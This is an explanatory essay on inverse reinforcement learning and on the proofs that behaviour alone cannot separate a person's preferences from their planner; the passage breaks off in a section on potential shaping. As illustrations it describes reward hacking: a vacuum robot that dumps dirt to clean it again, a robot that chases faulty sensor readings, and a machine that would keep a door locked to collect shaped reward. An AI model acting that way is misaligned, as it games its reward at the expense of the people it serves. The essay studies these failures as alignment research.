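# Inverse reinforcement learning after the impossibility results on inferring preferences

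## What inverse reinforcement learning is and why it was meant to find human values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring what an agent, such as a driver, a pilot, a shopper or a machine, is trying to achieve from what it does. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives each situation and action a number for how good it is to that agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a machine learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. IRL is called inverse because it starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function. Robotics researchers wanted it for teaching machines skills that are hard to program. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, later saw it as a way to give machines human values without anyone having to write those values down.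 That second use lost favour after about 2017.

### States, actions and rewards

Both problems share a setting, the Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in some state, such as a car's position and speed, and picks an action, such as braking. Probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action then determine the next state. The reward function R gives each state and action its number. A policy, written π, is a rule for what the agent does in each state, or with what probability. Because actions have later consequences, the agent does not simply grab the largest reward within reach. It tries to maximise the expected value of a sum over time:

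R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

The subscripts are step numbers. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to reward one step later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts for 7.29 now; with γ = 0.5, it counts for 1.25. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of what follows if the agent acts optimally from then on.

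Reinforcement learning goes from R to π, and IRL goes from π back to R. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the inverse problem its standard form. Their observer knows the states, the actions and the transition probabilities, and watches an agent that behaves optimally. Which reward functions would make that behaviour optimal? For a finite set of states and rewards that depend on the state alone, they found the exact condition. Label the action that the policy takes as action 1. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

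(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R is now a list of rewards, one per state, I is the identity matrix, and Pₐ is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state for an agent that keeps following the policy. So the condition requires that, from every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under any other action.

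Far too many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere passes, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and handled it with rules of thumb. Among the rewards that pass, they favoured those under which the observed actions beat the next-best ones by a wide margin, and they favoured small rewards concentrated in a few states. The search then becomes a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently. For larger problems, they wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's average speed, so that only the weights had to be found. Suboptimal behaviour causes most of the difficulty in inferring human values, and according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell named it as an important problem for later work.

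### Why infer a reward when a machine could copy the behaviour

Writing a reward function by hand is hard. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which the best policy for a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that even fitting a peg into a hole from camera images takes a non-trivial reward function. Tasks that involve people are much harder to write rewards for. A programmer who wants a self-driving car to respect both stop signs and pedestrians would have to decide exactly how much more the pedestrians matter.

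Demonstrations avoid this problem, but using them does not require IRL. A machine could learn to do whatever people did in each state, which is called imitation learning and is enough for many tasks. Ng and Russell argued for IRL on the grounds that the reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. A driver's policy has to cover every traffic situation the driver could meet. The reward behind it may consist of a few weights on arriving soon, staying on the road and not hitting anyone, and those weights should still apply in a city the driver has never visited.

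Economists have relied on this kind of transfer for decades in a parallel field called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has been among the world's highest for so long that the records hold little evidence of how people would behave under a lower one. A model that only summarised past choices would have had almost no data for predicting the effect of a tax cut. A team of economists instead estimated what Danish car owners want from their cars, then computed how they would respond to tax rates that nobody had tried. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher petrol tax would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

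For alignment, the most important reason to infer goals instead of copying behaviour is that a system that copies a driver perfectly will only be as good as the driver. A system that has inferred the driver's goals can look for routes the driver would never have found. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of IRL, engineers at Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

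IRL can succeed without finding out what people want. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. That is enough for someone teaching a helicopter to fly. But a machine meant to do better than the expert needs the correct reward function, because once it departs from the expert's behaviour, it has only the reward to guide it.

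### Noisy choices and the Boltzmann formula

People do not always do what is best by their own lights, and an observer who insists on perfect optimality can do little with someone who chooses differently on different days. The usual remedy is to assume Boltzmann rationality, under which better options are exponentially more likely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability of choosing option c as

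P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ and the parameter β expresses how reliably the person picks the better ones. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows without limit the person always picks the best. When choices come in sequence, the Q-value of each action takes the place of r. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes this as the most popular model of imperfect choice in reward inference.

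Take Ana, who chooses between crisps and fruit each evening and takes crisps on 8 evenings out of 10. With only two options, dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum:

P(crisps) / P(fruit) = exp(β·[r(crisps) − r(fruit)]).

If 8 in 10 is her true rate, the left-hand side is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so β times the difference in reward is ln 4, about 1.39. With β = 1, Ana's inferred preference for crisps is 1.39. With β = 2 it is 0.69, because she chooses more reliably and a weaker preference is enough to explain the same evenings. Her choices determine only the product of β and the difference in reward. This is harmless as long as the same β applies to everything she does, since doubling all her rewards changes none of her decisions. But it matters when a machine has to weigh the crisps against something she chose with more care, or against what somebody else wants.

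Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, uses the same formula to update a probability distribution over reward functions. Suppose an observer who takes β to be 1 starts with even odds between the hypotheses that Ana prefers crisps by 1.39 and that she prefers fruit by 1.39. Each evening of crisps multiplies the odds in favour of crisps by four, and each evening of fruit divides them by four. After the ten evenings, the odds in favour of crisps are 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1.

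The exponential form has several justifications. Brian Ziebart and colleagues, who introduced maximum-entropy IRL in 2008, started from the average features of the demonstrations, such as how much motorway driving the observed routes contain. Many probability distributions over routes reproduce those averages, and they chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the data. When each action has only one possible outcome, this distribution makes the probability of each route proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The best-fitting reward weights are those that make the demonstrated routes most probable. Jeon and colleagues derive the same form by assuming that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

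Economists reached an equivalent model from a different assumption. In their standard model, a person always picks the best option, but each option carries a temporary bonus or penalty that the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this is the same model as maximum-entropy IRL once the scales are matched. The same reward function and discount factor give the same policy, and so the same distribution over everything an observer could record. In the economists' model, Ana took fruit twice because fruit was better for her on those two evenings, while in maximum-entropy IRL her reward never changed and her choices are partly random. No amount of data on her snacks could show which explanation is true.

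None of this shows that people are Boltzmann-rational. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the model is convenient but argues that inferring human values accurately will require richer models of bounded rationality. The assumption is also used for feedback other than demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues show that one formula can cover comparisons between two options, physical corrections to a robot's movement, and the decision to switch the robot off. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains that the assumption is also the standard way to model the human evaluator in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model on a reward function fitted to people's comparisons of its outputs.

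### The planner, a second unknown

Boltzmann rationality assumes that Ana's mistakes are random and that she makes serious ones less often than minor ones, so they average out over enough evenings. Habits can break this assumption. Suppose that Ana would rather eat fruit but takes crisps because the bag is next to the sofa. Her mistakes then all favour crisps, and more data makes the observer more confident of the wrong preference. After a hundred evenings at the same rate, the observer's odds in favour of crisps are 4⁶⁰, a number with 37 digits.

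Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the missing piece a planner. A planner is a map from reward functions to policies, so it takes what a person wants and returns what the person does. It contains all of the person's rationality, as well as their biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. *Human irrationality* builds several planners by changing one part of the value calculation at a time, for example to model a person who feels losses more than gains or one who looks only at the immediate reward. A planner p and a reward function R explain a policy π if p(R) = π.

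At least two planner-reward pairs explain Ana's choices. In one, she likes crisps and chooses with moderate reliability. In the other, she likes fruit but reaches for whatever is nearest, which is the crisps on eight evenings in ten. Assuming that she is optimal, or optimal with some noise, fixes the planner in advance. Only the reward function can then vary to fit her behaviour, so a habitual mistake is interpreted as something she wants. Mindermann and Armstrong note that repeated suboptimal actions throw off inference in this way. The stakes are low for crisps, but a very powerful machine with a mandate to give people what they want will work to bring about a mistake if it interprets that mistake as a wish.

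### The ambitious hope and the modest one

The 2018 essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most far-reaching version of the plan. An AI system would learn from human behaviour an explicit account of what humans care about, good enough that by maximising it the system would make the world better for people than they could themselves. The plan is appealing because small errors in a hand-written goal can lead to bad results, while machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in a vast space when it has data. To test whether the plan could work in principle, the essay assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including the reactions of people placed in simulated worlds with false memories of their lives, so faster computers could not fix a failure under these assumptions.

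Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the same hope as a procedure: observe what the user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and try to make the world better according to them. Christiano thought this a particularly promising angle on AI safety, partly because researchers could start building such systems at once. The difficulty was the model of human error, which Christiano called "the main affair." A more accurate model of a person can at best let a machine imitate that person perfectly. To do better than the person, the machine has to know which parts of the behaviour to discard, and it can learn that only from an account of the person's mistakes.

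Narrow value learning has a much more modest goal. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* gives the examples of a system that learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix a particular bug without introducing new ones. The system corrects mistakes the user would recognise, but does not try to work out what the user would want for civilisation in a thousand years. Within a small enough domain, people act roughly rationally, and a simple error model is about right. Christiano thought IRL could work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

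People disagree about whether the narrow kind is enough. A sufficiently capable machine will make long-term plans that no human would think of, and knowing what its user wants day to day is little help in judging whether those plans are good. The Arbital essay argues in reply that learning some modest goals would achieve a lot. For instance, people want to stay in control of the AI systems they deploy, and a machine that had learned that goal robustly could be very capable without first settling questions about population ethics. I find this reply persuasive, but much of the difficulty remains in getting a machine to learn the goal robustly.

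Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed the problem in a different way, by letting the person help. In cooperative IRL, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should therefore learn to fetch coffee for that person, not to get coffee for itself. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. In one of their examples, the human can make two items in any mix of paperclips and staples, after which the robot can make either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Acting alone, the human would make two paperclips. A robot that took this as expert behaviour, with no other information, would guess that paperclips are worth about 0.75 and make 90 of them,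 for a value of 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, a robot that expects to be taught can infer that the human values them almost equally and make 50 of each, for a value of 50. But the robot still needs a correct model of the human's planner, here meaning how the human chooses what to show it.

In 2018 Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the planner from the reward function. By then alignment researchers were already turning to other methods, while economists and engineers went on using IRL and related methods. Did the proofs and IRL's other difficulties justify the alignment researchers' shift, or did they give up on IRL too early? Which assumptions about people, or which further kinds of evidence, could make it possible to infer the reward function?

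## The proofs that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

No amount of watching Ana can establish whether she likes crisps or only has a habit of eating them. Mindermann and Armstrong posted a proof of this limit in December 2017 and presented it a year later at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Their paper contains a theorem with a one-line proof, a bound on how badly a machine could do as a result, and a longer argument that favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem. That argument is the paper's main contribution, and part of it is a conjecture.

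### An observer with nothing left to learn

The proof assumes that the observer knows everything observation could supply. This includes how the environment works and the person's entire policy, even what the person would do in states that never come up. For Ana, the policy covers evenings when the crisps are beside the sofa, evenings when they are on a high shelf, and evenings after a doctor has warned her about salt. The policies in the proof are deterministic, so suppose Ana now takes crisps every evening when the bag is beside the sofa. A state can include the whole history up to that point, so the set-up also covers people who remember and learn.

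Rewards can be any numbers between −1 and 1, and any function from reward functions to policies counts as a planner. One planner picks the best action, another picks the worst, and another picks the best action on Tuesdays and the nearest one on other days. The observer has to pick the right planner-reward pair from all those that fit the policy.

Researchers already knew of two milder kinds of ambiguity in IRL. Rescaling all the rewards is harmless, and when several reward functions fit the same optimal behaviour, an observer can tell them apart by watching the agent in enough different environments. More observation can't resolve the ambiguity from an unknown planner, because the observer in this proof has already seen how the person behaves everywhere.

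### Any goal fits any behaviour

Theorem 1 has two parts. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. For every planner p that can produce π, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

To prove the first half, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second half only restates what it means for a planner to be able to produce π. The proof is trivial, as Mindermann and Armstrong say, but it shows that Ana's behaviour rules out no reward function. She may love crisps, hate them or care only about the wallpaper, and in each case some planner maps that reward function to having a bag of crisps every evening.

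A better experiment would not settle the question on its own. Suppose Ana eats crisps when the bag is beside the sofa but takes fruit when it is on the high shelf. Most people would conclude that she prefers fruit and that the bag beside the sofa was a temptation. But a reward function gives a number to each action in each state, so it can also give crisps the higher number when they are beside the sofa and fruit the higher number when the crisps are on the shelf. A perfectly rational planner with that reward function would behave exactly as Ana does. To reject this explanation, the observer has to assume that her taste in snacks does not depend on where the bag is, which is reasonable but does not follow from the data.

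*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the point in terms of information as H(R, p) > H(π), where H is entropy, the average number of bits someone would need to learn to remove their uncertainty about something. The planner-reward pair therefore contains more information than the policy. Since the pair determines the policy, the difference is exactly the uncertainty about the pair that remains once the policy is known. The paper also assumes that someone who knows both the planner and the policy can deduce the reward function, but this is true only of planners that respond to rewards in enough detail. For example, someone who knew that Ana's planner always returned crisps would learn nothing about her tastes from seeing her choose them.

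### Why the machine can lose at least half

An unknown reward function would matter less if some cautious policy did tolerably well under all of the candidates. Mindermann and Armstrong rule this out with a theorem that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, for agents that read their reward from a faulty sensor. In one example, a household robot gets high readings whenever it stands in the shower. If those readings are wrong, it should do something else, such as bake cakes. But the sensor may instead be right about the shower and wrong about the cakes, and if any fault is possible, the robot cannot tell which is the case.

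The theorem is about regret, the reward lost by following one policy instead of the best one. For every policy the robot might adopt, some reward function gives that policy at least half the highest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the robot collects a total of G over t steps. In the mirror world, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and a different sensor fault keeps all the readings the same. The robot cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same in both and collects t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could reach in the original world. The robot's regret there is M − G. The best possible total in the mirror world is t − m, so the robot's regret there is (t − m) − (t − G), or G − m. The two regrets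 add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the world with the largest gap between M and m gives the theorem.

Suppose a machine buys Ana one of two snacks on each of 100 evenings without knowing which she prefers. Her preferred snack is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. If the machine buys crisps every time, it loses nothing if she prefers them and 100 if she doesn't. If it buys each snack on 50 evenings, it loses 50 whichever she prefers, and no plan has a smaller worst-case loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis with a later theorem of the same kind, uses a similar example, in which an agent doesn't know which of two states carries the reward. The agent can do no better than alternate between them, and it loses half the reward it could have had.

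How alarming this is depends on how seriously one takes the worst case. The bound treats the hypothesis that Ana hates everything she reaches for as no less credible than the hypothesis that she likes some of it. If a machine gave the first hypothesis a probability of one in a million, it would buy crisps, and its expected loss would be almost zero. Everitt and colleagues did not find their result surprising, because if every fault is allowed, the readings have no connection to the true reward. They took the result as a reason to specify that connection.

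A NeurIPS reviewer of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper thought this part contained nothing new. The earlier theorem already covered the case, the reviewer argued, because a planner turns a true reward into misleading behaviour much as a faulty sensor turns it into a misleading reading. After reading the reply, the reviewer still held this view and advised putting less weight on the theorem and more on the argument about simplicity. That seems right, since few people would have doubted Theorem 1's conclusion that behaviour reveals nothing about preferences to someone who makes no assumptions.

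### Occam's razor as a way out

Machine learning has many theorems of this type, called no-free-lunch theorems. They typically show that no learning method beats any other across all conceivable problems. In practice researchers don't worry much about them, because learning methods favour simple hypotheses and this seems to work well on real problems. The obvious approach here is likewise to pick the simplest planner-reward pair that fits Ana's behaviour. A planner that ignores what she wants seems contrived, so Occam's razor should rule it out.

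Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. A million sevens in a row have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain the digits. A simplicity prior turns these lengths into probabilities, usually by halving the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit of program, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less likely.

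Three strange explanations turn out to be very simple by this measure. Mindermann and Armstrong call them degenerate:

- The indifferent planner with zero reward. Ana wants nothing, and she takes crisps because that is what she does.
- The greedy planner with a reward for whatever is done. Her reward is 1 for each action that her policy selects and 0 for every other action, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
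- The anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward. Her reward is −1 for each action that her policy selects and 0 for the rest, and she always takes the action with the lowest.

Negating both parts of any pair (p, R) gives a fourth explanation. The planner −p reverses the sign of a reward function and hands the result to p. Given −R, it therefore passes R to p and produces the same behaviour, p(R). Suppose fruit is actually worth 1 to Ana and crisps 0, but out of habit she takes the crisps unless fruit is better by more than 1.5. The table compares this explanation with its sign-flipped version and the three degenerate ones. All five predict that she takes crisps every evening.

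| Explanation | Reward for crisps | Reward for fruit | How Ana chooses | What a machine should buy her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0 | 1 | Crisps, unless fruit is better by more than 1.5 | Fruit |
| Habit, sign-flipped | 0 | −1 | Crisps, unless crisps are better by more than 1.5 | Crisps |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Crisps, whatever the rewards | Either |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | The higher reward | Crisps |
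| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | The lower reward | Fruit |

When it has only one decision to explain, the greedy row seems to describe an ordinary person who likes crisps. Applied to Ana's whole life, it describes someone much less ordinary, who wanted to drop every plate she dropped and miss every train she missed, so a machine that accepted this explanation would find nothing in her life to improve.

The proof that these explanations are simple starts with the shortest program that outputs any planner-reward pair that fits. Adding an instruction that applies the planner to the reward function gives the policy. Another instruction wraps the policy as a planner that always returns it and attaches a reward of zero, which produces the indifferent pair with only a few extra lines. The greedy pair needs a function that outputs 1 if an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, and a loop that finds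 the largest value. The anti-greedy pair also needs two minus signs. If c is the largest number of extra bits, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair that fits, and every pair is within c bits of its own sign-flipped version.

A complexity measure that counts running time as well as program length might penalise the greedy planner, which has to check every action and runs the whole policy again for each check. Mindermann and Armstrong considered two such measures, one adding the running time to the program length and the other adding the logarithm of the running time. Neither helps against the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The other two pairs also survive if the planner can read the reward function's source code, because it can then recognise that the reward function is a wrapped policy, unwrap it and run it once. Mindermann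 and Armstrong only sketch this proof.

Limiting the reward function's complexity alone does not help either, because a zero reward is as simple as a reward function can be. Limiting only the planner's complexity fails because the greedy planner is simple. Some people have suggested to the authors that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But this would still allow a pair that uses the indifferent explanation for half of the states and the greedy one for the other half. The authors remark that most such suggestions come from a desire to get around the theorem, not from a principled view of what planners and rewards are.

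Practical machine learning uses regularisation, meaning various penalties on complicated models, rather than Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. In a note to Armstrong's shorter essay on the theorem, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to regularisation in general. Shah still thinks it suggests that regularisation would fail too.

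### The step that is a conjecture

So far the proof shows only that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, not that a simplicity prior would choose one of them. Suppose c is 100 bits and the simplest pair is the reasonable one, which people would accept as a fair account of Ana's wants and weaknesses. The degenerate pairs might then be up to 100 bits longer, and the prior could favour the reasonable pair over each of them by as much as 2¹⁰⁰ to 1.

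To close this gap, Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the simplest ones. They give three arguments, which they say are mostly qualitative because a formal definition of "reasonable" would more or less solve the problem.

The first is that human biases contain a lot of detail. In the experiments they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a person has to specify how large such a bias is in every situation, which takes many bits. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because under each one the person falls short by the same amount in every state.

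This argument is weaker than it looks. If the digits on a card change what someone pays for chocolate, the person's policy already includes that effect, and every pair that fits the policy has to encode it. The reasonable pair can be very long without being longer than the policy, so the relevant measure is how much information it needs beyond the policy.

The second argument is that people disagree about which behaviour counts as a mistake, even when they agree about the behaviour. American and Indian subjects gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. People who considered the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the policy determined what counts as a mistake, it would be odd for people who know the same facts to disagree this much. So a particular division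 of behaviour into wants and mistakes seems to contain information about whoever made it, and that information has to come from somewhere other than the policy.

The third argument is that philosophers, economists and computer scientists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one. This is weak evidence, since physicists have not found a complete theory of physics either, and few of them conclude that simplicity is a poor guide to it.

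The conjecture then depends on the form of the shortest description of a person's behaviour. If brains store goals separately from the process that works out how to reach them, the shortest program that reproduces Ana's behaviour might compute her goals first and her actions second, and the reasonable pair would take almost no extra bits to describe. If brains are a tangle of habits, drives and rules of thumb, the shortest program will have no such division, and adding one will take extra bits. The second picture seems more likely for an evolved brain, but nobody has proved it. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiment on humans, which is a fair criticism of the conjecture but not of the theorems.

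The sign-flipped pair is a separate difficulty, because it does not depend on the conjecture. Whatever the reasonable pair is, its sign-flipped version has a complexity within c bits of its own. The two complexities need not be equal, since a double negation takes a few bits to write, and Occam's razor routinely removes pointless double negations from scientific theories. But a few bits are a small margin when the two explanations imply opposite actions, and the choice of programming language could reverse it. In a language with a built-in command for finding the smallest value and none for finding the largest, the anti-rational explanation might well be shorter.

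### Which language, and which hypotheses

The whole argument depends on the choice of language. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that their claims about simplicity are false in some languages. For example, a language could use the single symbol 0 for the reasonable pair and need millions of symbols for every other pair. The complexities that any two languages assign differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. They therefore restrict their results to languages in which the extra instructions take at most c bits, for some c that seems intuitively low. What counts as a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. One reviewer raised a related concern about an earlier draft, which set no upper limit on the constant. The set of "simplest" pairs grows exponentially with the constant, so belonging to it means little when the constant is large.

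The habit explanation of Ana's snacking does feel simple to people. Mindermann and Armstrong compare this to social skills, which seem easy to people but are very hard to code. In effect, people already think in a language with short words for wanting and for slipping up. A machine could use that language too, but someone would have to supply it, and the machine would then be relying on more than simplicity to infer Ana's preferences.

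In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah agreed that preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour without extra assumptions. Shah's own method, which learns a person's planner from behaviour in several environments, assumes that the person uses the same planner in all of them. Taken literally, this assumption rules nothing out, because a single planner could follow one rule on the sofa and an unrelated rule in the supermarket. Shah meant that one reasonable or simple planner covers every case. Shah thought such reliance on reasonableness was unavoidable and compared it to the problem of induction. People plan for tomorrow even though no observation can rule out that an unseen god will switch off the sun by then.

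The comparison makes Theorem 1 somewhat less troubling, because if a theorem of this kind discredited IRL, similar theorems would discredit all of science. But someone who makes a bad assumption about the sun will eventually make a false prediction, notice it and revise the assumption. The planner-reward pairs that fit Ana's policy all make the same predictions about her, so nothing she does can reveal that a machine has the wrong pair. Its assumptions about planners must be right at the start or be corrected using something other than her behaviour.

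### Requiring the agent to be good at something

A more ambitious reply is to limit which planners count. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy discusses Mindermann and Armstrong's argument and argues instead that behaviour can reveal what an agent wants. Kosoy proposes scoring each candidate goal by how well the agent achieves it and how short its description is, which penalises contrived goals. The score is roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to pursuing the goal.

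Suppose the shortest description of a chess program is a million bits long and no shorter program plays as well. The goal of winning at chess takes perhaps a thousand bits to write down, so nearly all of the million bits go towards skill at that goal, and the score is high. The program also perfectly achieves the goal of doing exactly what it does, but that goal takes about a million bits to write down because it contains the whole program, so the score is around zero. A goal of zero also scores badly, since every program achieves it equally well. So does the goal of losing, because a program that resigns on the first move is far shorter and loses more reliably. Kosoy's two requirements therefore remove all three degenerate pairs and the sign-flipped one.

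Neither requirement would be enough alone. The greedy pair has zero regret, so it passes any test of competence, and the zero reward passes any test for simple goals. Mindermann and Armstrong's counterexamples to limits on complexity do not apply to the two requirements together, but their general answer does. They use the term normative assumptions for beliefs, not drawn from observation, about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. The requirement that people be competent at what they want is such a belief. It is much weaker than assuming that people are optimal, and most people would accept it, but nothing in Ana's behaviour could establish it. On this reading, Kosoy satisfies the theorem's terms with rather modest assumptions rather than refuting it.

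The proposal also has gaps. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two different goals, the goals must be essentially equivalent, but has since marked the original conjecture as false and hopes that another version holds. Choosing a different programming language can also change the inferred goal. Kosoy accepts that there is no canonical way to assign a goal to a rock, but expects the answer to become stable for strongly goal-directed systems. It is unclear where people fall between these extremes.

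The method is also hard to use to help anyone, because the inference becomes exact only as the agent approaches perfection, and a perfect agent leaves a machine nothing to improve. If the agent is imperfect, errors in the inferred goal may cancel whatever the machine gains by pursuing it more skilfully. Kosoy proposes giving the machine some advantage over the person, such as faster computation, so that it could pursue the person's goal better even when the person already acts nearly as well as they can.

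Even if all of this works, much remains unsettled in Ana's case. If we knew only that she takes crisps every evening, a test for competence and simple goals would indicate that she likes crisps. If we applied the test to her whole life, it might indicate that she is good at staying healthy and that the crisps are a lapse. The result would depend on how the extra bits needed to write an exception for crisps into her goals compare with the loss of skill implied by calling them a mistake.

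### What an extra assumption can and cannot do

The theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner, and the argument about simplicity extends it to an observer who assumes only that the answer is simple. Neither covers an observer who assumes a little more, and Mindermann and Armstrong write that their result is "no reason for despair". They regard the usual assumption of random mistakes as too strong, because it excludes bias, and simplicity as too weak, but they see many possible assumptions in between. They hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, would determine the rest. They also suggest studying how a person reaches a decision as well as the decision itself, using the example of a poker player. They point out that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines,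 so people must share assumptions that make these judgements possible.

Some modest assumptions are too weak to help the robot. After their no-free-lunch theorem, Everitt and colleagues assumed that the designers had made some states certainly safe and that the sensor was wrong in only a few of the others. They constructed cases with at most two faulty states in which the robot still loses almost everything, about 95 per cent of the maximum at each step if there are 20 risky states. The robot explores, settles on the state that looks best given its readings, and stays there. But the same readings are compatible with a world where that state is one of the two faulty ones and is nearly worthless. Adding the assumption that good states are common did not prevent this loss. Everitt and colleagues then turned to set-ups in which the robot can learn about a state without being in it, for example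 from a person's actions or from stories, so that it can check one source against another. These set-ups need assumptions too, because faults that are consistent across all the sources look the same as no faults.

In *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong lists the claim that no simple definition can separate a bias from a preference unless it connects with human judgement. Armstrong holds that every claim on the list is true, and that the key question is to what extent, meaning how little supervision or how few assumptions would be enough. In Ana's case, two assumptions might be enough. The first is that her taste in snacks does not depend on where the bag is, and the second is that she takes the snack she likes better when both are equally easy to reach. An observer who sees her choose fruit with both bowls on the table can then conclude that she ate the crisps beside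 the sofa out of habit.

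## Theorems on what happens when the assumed model of the human is wrong

If an observer knows Ana's planner, the unknown-planner theorem no longer applies. Her complete policy still fits infinitely many reward functions, but they differ only in a way that is often harmless. An observer who is slightly wrong about her planner is much worse off, at least in theory. Researchers disagree about how often the bad cases would occur in practice.

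### What the right model leaves open

Give every state a number Φ, called its potential. Potential shaping turns a reward function R into

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and E[Φ(s′)] is the average potential of the states that could come next. Along any path, the potential of each state comes in at one step and goes out at the next, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. Only the potential of the starting state is left over, and no action can change that. All the actions in a state therefore gain or lose the same amount of Q-value. Since the Boltzmann formula depends only on differences between Q-values, R and R′ produce the same behaviour.

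Kang sets out the proof along with its converse, which the economists Magnac and Thesmar established in 2002. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the maximum-entropy model, with the same discount factor and environment, they differ only by potential shaping. Researchers call this partial identifiability because behaviour narrows the reward function down to a family, but not to a single member.

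For example, suppose Ana's flat has two states, the kitchen and the sofa, and at each step she can stay or move to the other. Her discount factor is 0.9. The "sitting reward" in the table gives her 1 for each step she starts on the sofa. The "shaped reward" adds a potential of 10 for the sofa and 0 for the kitchen.

| What Ana does | Sitting reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the kitchen | 0 | 0 |
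| Goes from the kitchen to the sofa | 0 | 9 |
| Stays on the sofa | 1 | 0 |
| Goes from the sofa to the kitchen | 1 | −9 |

According to the shaped reward, Ana loves setting off for the sofa, gets nothing from sitting on it and hates getting up. But under both reward functions, the action that puts her on the sofa next is always better than the alternative by exactly 0.9, so no observation of her in this flat could show which reward function is hers.

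This makes no difference if the machine will act in the same flat with the same discount factor. Both reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order, so the same plan is best under both, even if Ana would never have thought of it.

The difference between the sitting reward and the shaped reward matters a great deal if the flat changes. Suppose someone locks the kitchen door while Ana is inside, so she stays in the kitchen when she tries to go to the sofa. She now gets nothing under the sitting reward, but under the shaped reward she gets 9 every time she walks into the door. That is worth 90 in total, compared with 9 when the door was open, so a machine that planned with the shaped reward would keep the door locked if it could.

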